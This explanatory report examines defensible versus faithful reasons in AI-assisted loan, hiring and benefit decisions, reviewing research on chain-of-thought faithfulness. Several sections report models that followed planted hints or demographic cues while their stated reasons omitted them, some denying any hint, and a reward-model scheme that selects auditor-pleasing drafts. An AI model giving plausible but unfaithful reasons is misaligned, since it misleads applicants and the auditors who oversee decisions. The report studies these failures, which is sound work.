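# Defensible Records and Faithful Reasons in AI-Assisted Decisions

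## What a decision record contains, and two ways to judge it

Lenders, employers and public authorities use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit payment. A *decision record* is everything kept about one such decision: the inputs, the version of the system, its output, the stated reasons, and the name of whoever approved the result. The *stated reasons* are the written explanation of the outcome. An *auditor* here is anyone who judges the record afterwards without having seen the decision made, such as a court, a regulator, an internal reviewer or an automated checker.

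An auditor can ask whether the stated reasons would justify the decision, and whether those reasons led to it. The answers may differ, because whoever writes the reasons usually knows what an auditor will accept.

### How AI enters a decision

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes an approach to record-keeping that borrows from English administrative law. It distinguishes automated processes that produce a decision directly from those that produce information on which a person bases a decision, in whole or in part. That information takes several forms, and the record depends on which form it takes.

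A model may score the case, and the record then holds the input fields, the score and the pass mark. Either a fixed rule or a person turns the score into an outcome, and many lenders combine the two. *Comment for 1002.9*, guidance to lenders from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes systems that approve or refuse the clear cases on the score and pass those in a "gray band" to a member of staff. If the model recommends an outcome, the record should also show whether the person followed the recommendation. A language model can also draft the reasons for an outcome that came from somewhere else. A person reads the draft and gives a *sign-off*, the formal approval of a decision or of reasons that an AI system drafted, and the file then contains fluent prose above that person's name. If the system makes the decision without a person, the file may contain only an output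 and an automatic notice, with no name.

Some uses are hard to place among these. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that claimants may correct the transcript but do not see the summary, which is read by the civil servant who decides the claim. The Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that the ministry's experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. Officially, a person made the decision, and the file contains a complete transcript. But if that person relied on a faulty summary, the fault may have affected the decision even though the transcript is accurate.

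Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for gaps that arise because the people running a system never thought to record part of the process. They also warn that an incomplete record can mislead people about where a problem lies.

### What a log proves and what a reason proves

A *log* is a list of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. An entry might record the time, the model version, the inputs and the output. Stated reasons are an argument addressed to a reader. In the EU's AI Act, Article 12 (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to allow automatic event logs, and Article 86 (in the European Commission's online edition) entitles many of the people affected to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

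A log's value as evidence depends on which fields it records. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) contrasts ordinary compliance logging, which typically records that a decision happened and which system made it, with a fuller trace that includes the data available, the model version, the features computed from the data, the thresholds, the outcome and any human override. An auditor can use the ordinary log to confirm that a decision took place, and may be able to use the fuller trace to run the decision again.

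Many current systems look up documents, call other software and pass results between several models before they produce an answer. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that even with ample logs of these steps, a provider may be unable to tell which one determined a contested decision.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented case to show how narrow the proof can be. A firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks a confirmation in the chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the server that issues formal permissions has no record of one for that email. If the server's log is complete, that one email contradicts the firm's claim. No log records what the person who clicked understood or intended, and a loan officer's sign-off has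 the same limit.

Zhao also separates a log's integrity from its completeness. An auditor can use cryptographic signatures to detect an altered entry, but needs a second record from a different writer to detect an event that nobody entered.

Stated reasons prove that the organization gave this account of its decision, which commits the organization to defending that account, but they do not prove that the account is true. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of what decision records must contain, makes the general point that any procedure that reads only the record returns the same answer for a true record and a false one of the same form. To test how much automated checks can catch, Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records, each copy with one defect, and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected every copy that lacked a required property and accepted all the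 others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were blank. Brandes chose the defects himself, so the counts are no guide to error rates in real files, but the acceptance of that record shows that a valid format guarantees very little.

Reasons given in practice can be nearly as bare. Brandes sampled 25 statements that online platforms had filed in an EU database to explain restrictions on content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, with Brandes checking the coding.

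### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender has a written policy that allows staff to refuse any applicant whose debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes on housing and debt payments) is above 40%. Staff may also approve such an applicant if the rest of the file is strong. The policy forbids any use of the applicant's postcode.

A ratio of 41% is unremarkable. *§ 36.4340 Underwriting standards*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets a standard of 41% or less for home loans guaranteed by the US Department of Veterans Affairs and lets a supervisor approve higher ratios with a written justification. The invented lender is slightly stricter than this.

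An applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 41% asks this lender for a loan. The lender's scoring model, built by a supplier, uses the whole application form, including the postcode. The rest of her file earns 640 points. The model subtracts 10 for the ratio and 45 for the postcode, leaving 585. The pass mark is 600, so the model refuses the loan. A language model then receives the application, the outcome and the lender's list of permitted grounds, but not the points, and drafts one sentence: "The lender refused the loan because the applicant's debt-to-income ratio of 41% exceeds 40%." A loan officer checks the ratio against her payslips, finds it correct and signs off.

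The stated ratio is correct and the policy allows it as a ground for refusal, but it did not decide the outcome. A *counterfactual test* shows this by changing one fact in the case and running the decision again to see whether the outcome changes. With a ratio of 39% and no deduction for it, the applicant would score 595 and still be refused. With a postcode that carries no deduction, she would score 630 and be approved. The postcode is an *unstated factor*, a feature of the case that changes the decision but is missing from the stated reasons.

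Something close to this happened in Finland. In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who was buying building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes the case. The company first said it owed him no justification, then pointed to a rating from an outside scoring service. He had no record of missed payments, and the service had scored him on factors such as his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. Nobody had looked at his income. He would have met the company's criteria if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. A Finnish tribunal later prohibited the practice. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, dates the decision to 21 March 2018. "Your credit rating was too low" was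 true, but it gave him almost no information about what had counted against him. The invented lender's sentence is worse in one respect, because it sounds complete.

### Defensible, plausible and faithful

A decision is *defensible* when an auditor would accept its stated reasons as permitted and sufficient. The refusal is defensible because the lender's policy permits the ratio as a ground, and a ratio above 40% is enough on its own for a refusal. An auditor needs only the policy and the file to establish this, not the scoring model.

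Stated reasons are *plausible* when a reader finds them convincing, and *faithful* when they name the factors that moved the decision and omit none that mattered. Reasons can be plausible without being faithful. This distinction comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about software that processes language. They define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". They credit Herman (2017) and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) with the underlying idea. Researchers still use these definitions, for example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

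A reason can be both plausible and defensible, or only one of them. "Borrowers in this postcode default more often" may convince a reader, but the lender's own policy rules it out. A ratio one point over the limit is a permitted and sufficient ground for refusal, but an experienced loan officer who has seen the lender approve dozens of people at 41% might not believe it was the reason.

A *rationalization* is a set of stated reasons fitted to a decision that other factors produced. It can occur without anyone lying. At the invented lender, for example, the language model picked the permitted ground that best suited the file, and the officer honestly confirmed the figure. *Post hoc* means only that the reasons appeared after the decision was settled.

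None of these words means the decision was right. A lender can refuse someone for a permitted and genuine reason, and that person might still have repaid the loan in full. Brandes therefore separates the merits of a decision from the truth of its record, and points out that an accurate record of a wrong decision lets a reviewer find the error.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Human judgment, even an expert's, therefore measures only plausibility. Showing that people work better with the explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking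 highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights bear no relation to how the system reached any answer.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* concludes that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. It cites 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues, who scrambled a model's internal values and found that the output of some explanation methods stayed the same, which means those methods could not have been describing the model.

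How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants the reasons for. *Follow the Norm* (2026), a study of the reasons that language models give, defends judging an AI system on the account it offers. It argues that people already hold each other accountable this way, since nobody can observe another person's inner processes, and that even a post hoc account shows which norms the system appeals to. This approach suits an auditor who wants to know what the lender regards as an acceptable ground, but not one who needs to know whether the lender is turning people away by postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

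### Four versions of the loan record

Defensible and faithful combine in four ways. In every row below the lender refuses the same applicant.

| Version | What moved the outcome | Stated reasons | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensible and faithful | The ratio. This version of the model has no postcode field and refuses everyone above 40%. | "Debt-to-income ratio of 41% exceeds 40%." | The policy permits the ground, and at 39% the applicant would have received the loan. |
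| Defensible only | The postcode | "Debt-to-income ratio of 41% exceeds 40%." | The policy permits the ground, but at 39% the model would still have refused. |
| Faithful only | The postcode | "The postcode cost 45 points. Without that deduction the application would have passed." | The account is correct, and the policy forbids the ground. |
| Neither | The postcode | "The applicant changed jobs last year." | The policy does not list job changes as a ground, and the model has no field for them. |

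The two defensible versions contain the same sentence, so an auditor who has only that sentence, the policy and the payslips cannot tell them apart. This is an example of Brandes's general point.

Better drafting also cannot make the record of the postcode refusal both defensible and faithful. While the postcode drives the outcome, the writer has to choose between an acceptable account and a true one, and the lender can get both only by changing the model. Anyone who must produce an acceptable file therefore has a standing reason to leave the postcode out of it. A lender that reads faithful reasons, however, gets an early warning that the model breaks its policies.

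Real cases are often less clear. Suppose the model had deducted 20 points for the ratio and 30 for the postcode, for a score of 590. Removing either deduction would now raise the score above 600. The ratio did matter, and a counterfactual test on it would seem to confirm the sentence that cites it. But the sentence is still unfaithful because it omits the postcode. Only a test on the postcode would reveal the omission, and nothing in the stated reasons would prompt an auditor to run one. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose something by simplifying, and they propose grading faithfulness by degree. On such a scale, this sentence would rank above the one in the original case but well below a full account.

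### Why timing does not settle the matter

Knowing whether reasons came before or after a decision does little to show whether they can be trusted. In the loan file, the language model wrote its sentence after the scoring model had returned 585 and before the loan officer signed. The reasons are therefore post hoc if the score settled the matter and prior if the sign-off did, but the postcode changed the outcome in both cases.

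Reasons produced after a decision can be faithful. The CFPB describes one acceptable method for choosing reasons after a credit score has been calculated. The lender finds the average score on each factor among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, then reports the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below that average. Suppose those borderline applicants lose an average of 4 points for their ratio and 5 for their postcode, while the refused applicant loses 10 and 45. Her shortfalls are 6 and 40 points, so the postcode heads the list. The method finds the true reason in this case because it starts from the points that produced the refusal. It could miss the true reason in other cases, since the largest shortfall need not be the one that would reverse the outcome.

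Reasons written before a decision can be built to reach a wanted answer. For example, a branch manager who wants fewer loans in one district might ask a loan officer for an affordability assessment before anyone runs the model. The officer, knowing what the manager wants, lists every debt but leaves out the applicant's yearly December bonus. She arrives at a ratio of 41%, which would have been 38% with the bonus, and recommends refusal. Her assessment predates the decision, and the refusal follows from it step by step, but it is still a rationalization because the manager's wish determined which figures she included.

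Order does matter when the recorded reasoning produces the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. VERDICT uses logic solvers, programs that work out what follows from formal conditions, to derive the decision, a trace of the derivation and a list of the conditions that would reverse it, rather than asking a language model for a verdict and an explanation together. A language model then puts the result into words for the clinician. The trace cannot misdescribe the solver's reasoning because it is that reasoning. The final wording still needs to be checked, as does the step that turned the patient's details into formal conditions. Jacovi and Goldberg would hold such a system to the same tests as any other, since they treat "interpretable by design" as a claim that needs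 verification.

An auditor can therefore use timing as a clue. Brandes accepts that a record written late may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalization, so he wants the deciding body to write the record when it issues the decision. One of his checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. He adds that a timestamp is only another statement in the record.

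### Chain of thought and reward models

Language models blur the order of events further, because many of them write out step-by-step text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Given the loan application, a model might list the income, add up the debts, arrive at 41%, compare that with 40% and then write "refuse". These steps can shape the answer, since a language model produces each word from all the text that precedes it. But that text also includes the application form, so the postcode on the form can shape the answer without appearing in the steps. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and *Follow the Norm* acknowledges a debate about this that goes back to 2023 studies by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues.

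A *reward model* scores another model's responses. Developers use the scores to choose the best of several responses, or to train the other model to produce high-scoring responses more often. They commonly train the reward model on examples of people preferring one response to another, and it learns to predict those people's preferences.

Suppose the invented lender trains a reward model on its notes of which refusal letters its internal auditors accepted. For each new refusal, the language model writes twenty drafts, and the lender files the one with the highest score. The score is *r*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the file as an auditor sees it and *y* is a draft. The formula does not include the factors that drove the decision. Suppose two refusals have identical visible files and the same twenty drafts, but the ratio alone drove one and the postcode alone drove the other. The same draft scores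 highest for both, and it is unfaithful for at least one of them.

Such selection may not always make reasons worse. If the scoring model used only permitted factors, the most acceptable draft would often be the true one. Auditors who favour specific, verifiable details may also make the drafts more accurate. The effect depends largely on how often the real factors are ones an auditor would reject, and on whether anyone compares the drafts with the decision as well as with the file.

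Staff also respond to what auditors accept. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that keeping records for accountability can itself cause harm. It draws on a survey of 100 practitioners. According to Brandes's summary of the results, most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organization thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, put events into favourable categories, or falsified entries. An organization can therefore reward defensibility through a training signal or through its staff's ordinary wish to get a file past review. This raises the question of how rewarding defensibility affects faithfulness.

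## Whether a model's stated reasons match what moved its decision

Language models give reasons even when nobody is selecting which reasons to show an auditor. To find out how faithful those reasons are, researchers usually plant a factor in the input, test whether the model would have decided differently without it, and then check whether the stated reasons mention it.

### Planted hints

In a hint experiment, a model answers the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model picks A without the hint and B with it, the researcher concludes that the hint changed the answer and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

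Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased prompts with answer patterns or suggestions from supposed authorities. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations never mentioned the cause. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model followed a hint but wrote "I don't see any hints in this question". However, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without that training.

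Young ran the experiment on twelve reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions from academic tests. In 10,276 runs, a text hint changed the model's answer to the option the hint pointed to. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of those runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

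These levels depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test against 39% in the earlier one, probably in part because Young worded the hints more bluntly. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 runs put the overall rate at 82.6%. The differences between hints are more informative:

| What the hint tells the model | Reasoning text openly relies on the hint | Hint words in the reasoning text but not in the answer |
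|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 62.7% |

Models were least likely to report the influence of an expert's opinion or of an earlier answer attributed to them. Real case files contain many similar cues, such as a colleague's note or a previous decision on the same claim.

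The last column comes from a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), which compares the two texts a reasoning model produces, its chain of thought and the final answer that a user normally reads. In the 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted option, words related to the hint appeared in both texts 32.4% of the time, only in the chain of thought 55.4%, only in the answer 0.5%, and in neither 11.8%. An earlier count in *Lie to Me* found such words in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

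This gap probably overstates how much the answers conceal. Young searched for keywords, and some of them, such as "source" and "pattern", can turn up in a long text for unrelated reasons. The answers are also much shorter than the chains of thought, and the prompt told the model to select one option without asking it to list its influences. The gap still matters for record-keeping, because an organization that files the answer and discards the chain of thought loses most of the mentions.

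### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to how researchers interpret these experiments. They argue that a short text cannot report everything that happens inside a model, so a missing hint may show only that the explanation is incomplete. They ran the usual test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the hint-driven answers unfaithful. When they replaced the chain of thought in those cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the text had contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint.

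They also sampled each model repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen attempts. The chance stayed below 50% for the other two models, and extra attempts hardly raised it for hints placed in metadata or visual marks. A further analysis indicated that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer through the reasoning text. In a loan decision, for instance, a postcode might lead the model to describe an ordinary debt ratio in harsher terms, which might then lead it to refuse the loan.

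Stated reasons that leave out a factor that mattered are unfaithful, whatever caused the omission. The cause does affect the remedy, because some omissions may disappear when a model writes more or tries again. But a decision record usually holds only one explanation, so a more complete draft that nobody saved doesn't help a refused applicant.

### Interview decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on a more realistic task than quiz questions with planted hints. They gave models real résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With a simple prompt, the instruction worked, and interview rates for the groups were nearly equal. They then added details that an employer might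 include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

Keyword searches and a review by another model found no mention of race or gender in the models' stated reasons. Karvonen and Marks looked most closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which has a reasoning mode. They checked its reasons for the 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal changed its decision, and again found no mention of race or gender.

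Karvonen and Marks also traced the cause inside several downloadable models. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. The researchers separately averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and prompts about white people, and treated the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. They did the same for gender. During each hiring decision, they then reset the activations to the midpoint along both directions. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below one. This is good evidence that the models' internal representation of race and gender produced the gaps, but the check of written reasons covered commercial models whose activations the researchers could not access.

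The same edit also worked on résumés that had no names but listed membership of an alumni network. Before the edit, models favoured graduates of historically Black colleges such as Howard over graduates of Georgetown or Emory. An employer that removes names from its files may therefore leave the factor in place.

### A search for factors that models leave out

Karvonen and Marks chose the factors, race and gender, in advance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice. Its method looks for *unverbalized biases*. An unverbalized bias is close to an unstated factor but is defined over many cases, and "bias" means any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair.

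A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might sway a decision. For each factor, another model writes two versions of every application *x*. The version *x*⁺ strengthens the factor, and *x*⁻ weakens or reverses it. The model under test decides both. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which it accepts only *x*⁺, and *c* the number in which it accepts only *x*⁻. The factor is an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

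1. *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain.
2. The model cites the factor as a justification in at most 30% of the *b* + *c* pairs in which the decision flipped.

For the first condition, Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same decision in both versions and checks whether flips are equally common in both directions. The usual statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the number of flips in each direction, and a large value is evidence against an even split. Testing many factors would produce some false alarms, so they divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of factors tested.

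They applied the method to seven models, all released in 2025, on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. It produced 52 findings, some of them overlapping versions of the same factor. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. In the loan task, five favoured women, three favoured applicants with fluent English, and two favoured formal writing. In the university task, four favoured minority applicants and three favoured women. Nobody had specified English fluency or writing style in advance as factors to test.

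More reassuringly, the models' stated reasons included many of the factors that moved their decisions, such as a candidate's distance from the job and international experience. In a comparison of two related Qwen models on the loan task, the citation check screened out about 97% of the possible factors. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographic details so often that the method found no unverbalized bias in its admissions decisions, though Arcuschin and colleagues think the underlying preferences were still there.

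The effects were also small, averaging 3.4 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 to 6.0. An average effect would be a net change of about 34 decisions in a thousand. For 17 of the 52 findings, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. That count probably overstates the uncertainty, because Arcuschin and colleagues used a formula for independent groups, which tends to give wider intervals than paired data need.

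The citation rule, however, is lenient. A factor that a model cites in only 31% of flipped pairs still counts as openly cited. A dismissal also counts as a citation. Grok wrote that one applicant's background was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which passes the check even if the background affected the outcome. The 52 findings are therefore weak evidence of how many individual files omit a factor that mattered.

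To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain loan applicants, secretly in half the trials and openly in the other half. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly did not flag any of the 40 open ones.

### One loan factor in numbers

Claude Sonnet 4 judged two versions of each loan application, which differed in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Over 2,500 inputs, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often (*p* = 9.15 × 10⁻⁷).

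In the example Arcuschin and colleagues print, both responses discuss the same debt-to-income ratio. One treats it as an insurmountable problem, and the other finds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighs it. Neither cites religion. As with the invented lender's refusal, an auditor who checked the ratio would find it correct.

The published figures do not include the number of flips, but the formula for McNemar's test allows an estimate. An effect of 3.7 points over 2,500 pairs means that *b* − *c* is about 92.5. The *p*-value corresponds to a test statistic of about 24.1. Dividing 92.5² by 24.1 gives about 355 flips in all, which split as follows:

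| Decisions on the two versions | Pairs (reconstructed) |
|---|---|
| Approved only with the minority religion | about 224 |
| Approved only with the majority religion | about 131 |
| Same decision on both | about 2,145 |

These counts are reconstructions. Because of rounding in the published effect alone, the total could be from about 345 to 365 flips. The counts are also based on the assumption that all 2,500 pairs were included in the test, and fewer pairs would imply fewer flips.

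The decision changed in about 14% of pairs, far more than the 3.7-point effect suggests. Many of those changes may have had nothing to do with religion, because the researchers ran each version only once, at a setting that leaves some randomness in the output. The model might have reversed its decision on an identical application. If random changes were split evenly between the two directions and belonging to a minority religion never hurt an applicant, then about 131 of the 224 approvals in the first row were due to chance and the other 93 to religion. A reviewer could not tell from any one of those 224 files whether chance or religion accounted for the approval.

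The reasons would seldom help. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the flips, or about 44 of the reconstructed 355.

In a second pair, Claude uses the same fact to support opposite decisions. A janitor named Andre Thompson reports an income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567. When the application describes him as Caucasian, Claude calls the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raises the possibility of fraud and rejects him. When it describes him as African American, Claude calls the income strong and approves the loan. Claude quotes the figures accurately in both responses, and a janitor's six-figure income is a sensible reason for caution. Over 1,490 such pairs, the effect was 6 points, and Claude cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the pairs where its decision flipped.

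### Answers that exist before the reasoning

If a model settles on an answer before it writes its reasons, the reasons are post hoc even though they come before the answer in the text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such answers in the activations of five small models, using four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the activations just before the first word of reasoning. They subtracted the average for runs that later ended in "no" from the average for runs that ended in "yes" to get a direction, then checked how closely the activations in new runs lined up with it.

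They scored this *probe* by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" run above a random "no" run, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It scored above 0.9 in all but one case on questions about anachronisms, social norms and sports. On logical deduction, where a chain of thought improved accuracy most, it scored between 0.69 and 0.88. The pattern suggests that models work out hard answers in the text but often have easy ones before they start writing. Karvonen and Marks suspect that résumé screening is closer to the easy kind, because a model can easily produce a plausible justification for either outcome.

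Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than pushing in a random direction. The reasoning changed to match. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a sports question, wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other runs the premises stayed true but the conclusion did not follow from them.

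Even when a probe can read a model's answer before the chain of thought begins, the chain of thought can still change that answer. On the anachronism questions the probe was almost perfect, yet every model changed its answer more than half the time when the researchers substituted a chain of thought containing a mistake.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) combined probes with planted hints. They kept only the runs in which the chain of thought never mentioned the hint. A probe applied before any reasoning predicted whether the hint would change the answer about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did from reading the complete text. A probe applied after the reasoning did better. A stronger model than GPT-5 nano might have found more in the text, and the models tested were small. Lenders would also struggle to use the technique on a model they rent,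 since suppliers seldom give customers access to activations.

### Reasons written for a known answer

At the invented lender, the language model that drafts the refusal letter is given the outcome before it writes. AI developers use a similar arrangement to produce training data. In *reverse chain-of-thought generation*, they give a model a question and its answer and have it write the steps in between. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the answer shapes those steps.

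Their simplest measure counts how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning. A deeper one, called trajectory anchoring, compares the model's uncertainty about each next word with and without sight of the answer. If *Q* is the question, *A* the answer and *R* the reasoning so far, it is the average over all positions of

*H*(next word | *Q*, *R*) − *H*(next word | *Q*, *A*, *R*),

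where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A high value means that the answer is guiding the writing word by word. A third measure captures how much easier the answer is to predict once the reasoning is available. Sound reasoning also scores above zero on that one, because it leads to its conclusion.

Peng and colleagues then told the model to reason step by step without revealing the answer until the end. Fewer of the answer's words appeared, but trajectory anchoring rose. They suggest that avoiding an answer requires the model to keep track of it. All three measures fell when the model wrote an abstract outline, with steps such as "plan" and "infer", before filling it in. The questions came from general chatbot use, so the size of the effect in loan or benefit letters is unknown. Still, if an organization tells its drafting model to write as if it did not know the outcome, the letter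 could depend more on that outcome while appearing more independent of it.

Asking for reasons first creates a different problem, because it can change the decision. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer survey questions about affordable housing in the role of a described US resident. Each model answered in three formats, giving only a choice, a choice followed by a short rationale, or a rationale followed by a choice. Cai and colleagues compared the last two formats with the first on 360 matched answers per model.

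| Model | Choices that changed when the rationale came first | Choices that changed when the choice came first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 1.4% |

The second column is a control, since a rationale written after the choice cannot have influenced it. For Phi-4, most of the change also appears in the control, so random variation or the different prompt may explain it. For Qwen and Gemma, putting the rationale first made a large difference and, on average, made their answers less supportive of the housing project.

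These results are consistent with the evidence on early answers. Writing a rationale may have gradually changed the models' answers, or the request for one may have changed them before the models wrote anything, since it was part of the prompt. The housing study cannot separate these two explanations. Either way, if an organization gets a decision without asking for reasons and then runs the case again with a request for them, it cannot assume that the second run explains the first.

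### What explanations help a reader predict

The studies so far mostly look for failures of faithfulness. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether a model's explanations help someone predict its behaviour. They reasoned that a faithful explanation reveals the criteria behind a decision, so it should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases.

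They gave a model a case, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and recorded its answer and explanation. They then picked another real case from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. A second model, the predictor, guessed how the first would answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

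This measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved. If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped the predictor on average, including those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and in the best cases the explanations corrected about a third of the predictor's mistakes.

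Some of this help could come from any sensible explanation of the same answer. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictor could be worked out from the case and the answer alone.

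The averages also obscure some bad failures. About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its stated reason was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the four men.

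### How both findings can hold

An explanation can be informative and still leave out something important. Suppose a model's loan decisions depend mainly on credit score and debt ratio, but religion also has a small effect. An explanation that names only the first two factors will help a reader predict most other decisions, because those factors settle most cases. A test that varies only religion will still reveal its effect and show that the explanation omits it.

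The two studies also sampled differently. Mayne and colleagues drew their comparison cases from real data and averaged over all of them. Arcuschin and colleagues searched for factors that models do not cite and reported the ones they found, so their results cannot show how informative the rest of a model's explanation was.

A tribunal therefore cannot rely on such explanations to determine whether religion affected a particular refusal, even though they help on average. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may offer too little assurance where safety is critical.

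In their task about predicting people's incomes, explanations misled more often when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age changed. This complicates the suspicion that models are especially unreliable about protected characteristics, since there is no obvious reason to hide the role of education or occupation. However, the measure counts only cases in which every predictor failed, and it could easily miss a shift of three or four points.

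### Objections to the tests

Mayne and colleagues avoid planted hints partly because newer models follow them less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue more broadly that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of themselves. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and trivial changes, such as a missing comma, can alter a decision. A model may also ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, so deleting the words it cited changes nothing. When another model writes the altered input, it may introduce patterns nobody intended to test.

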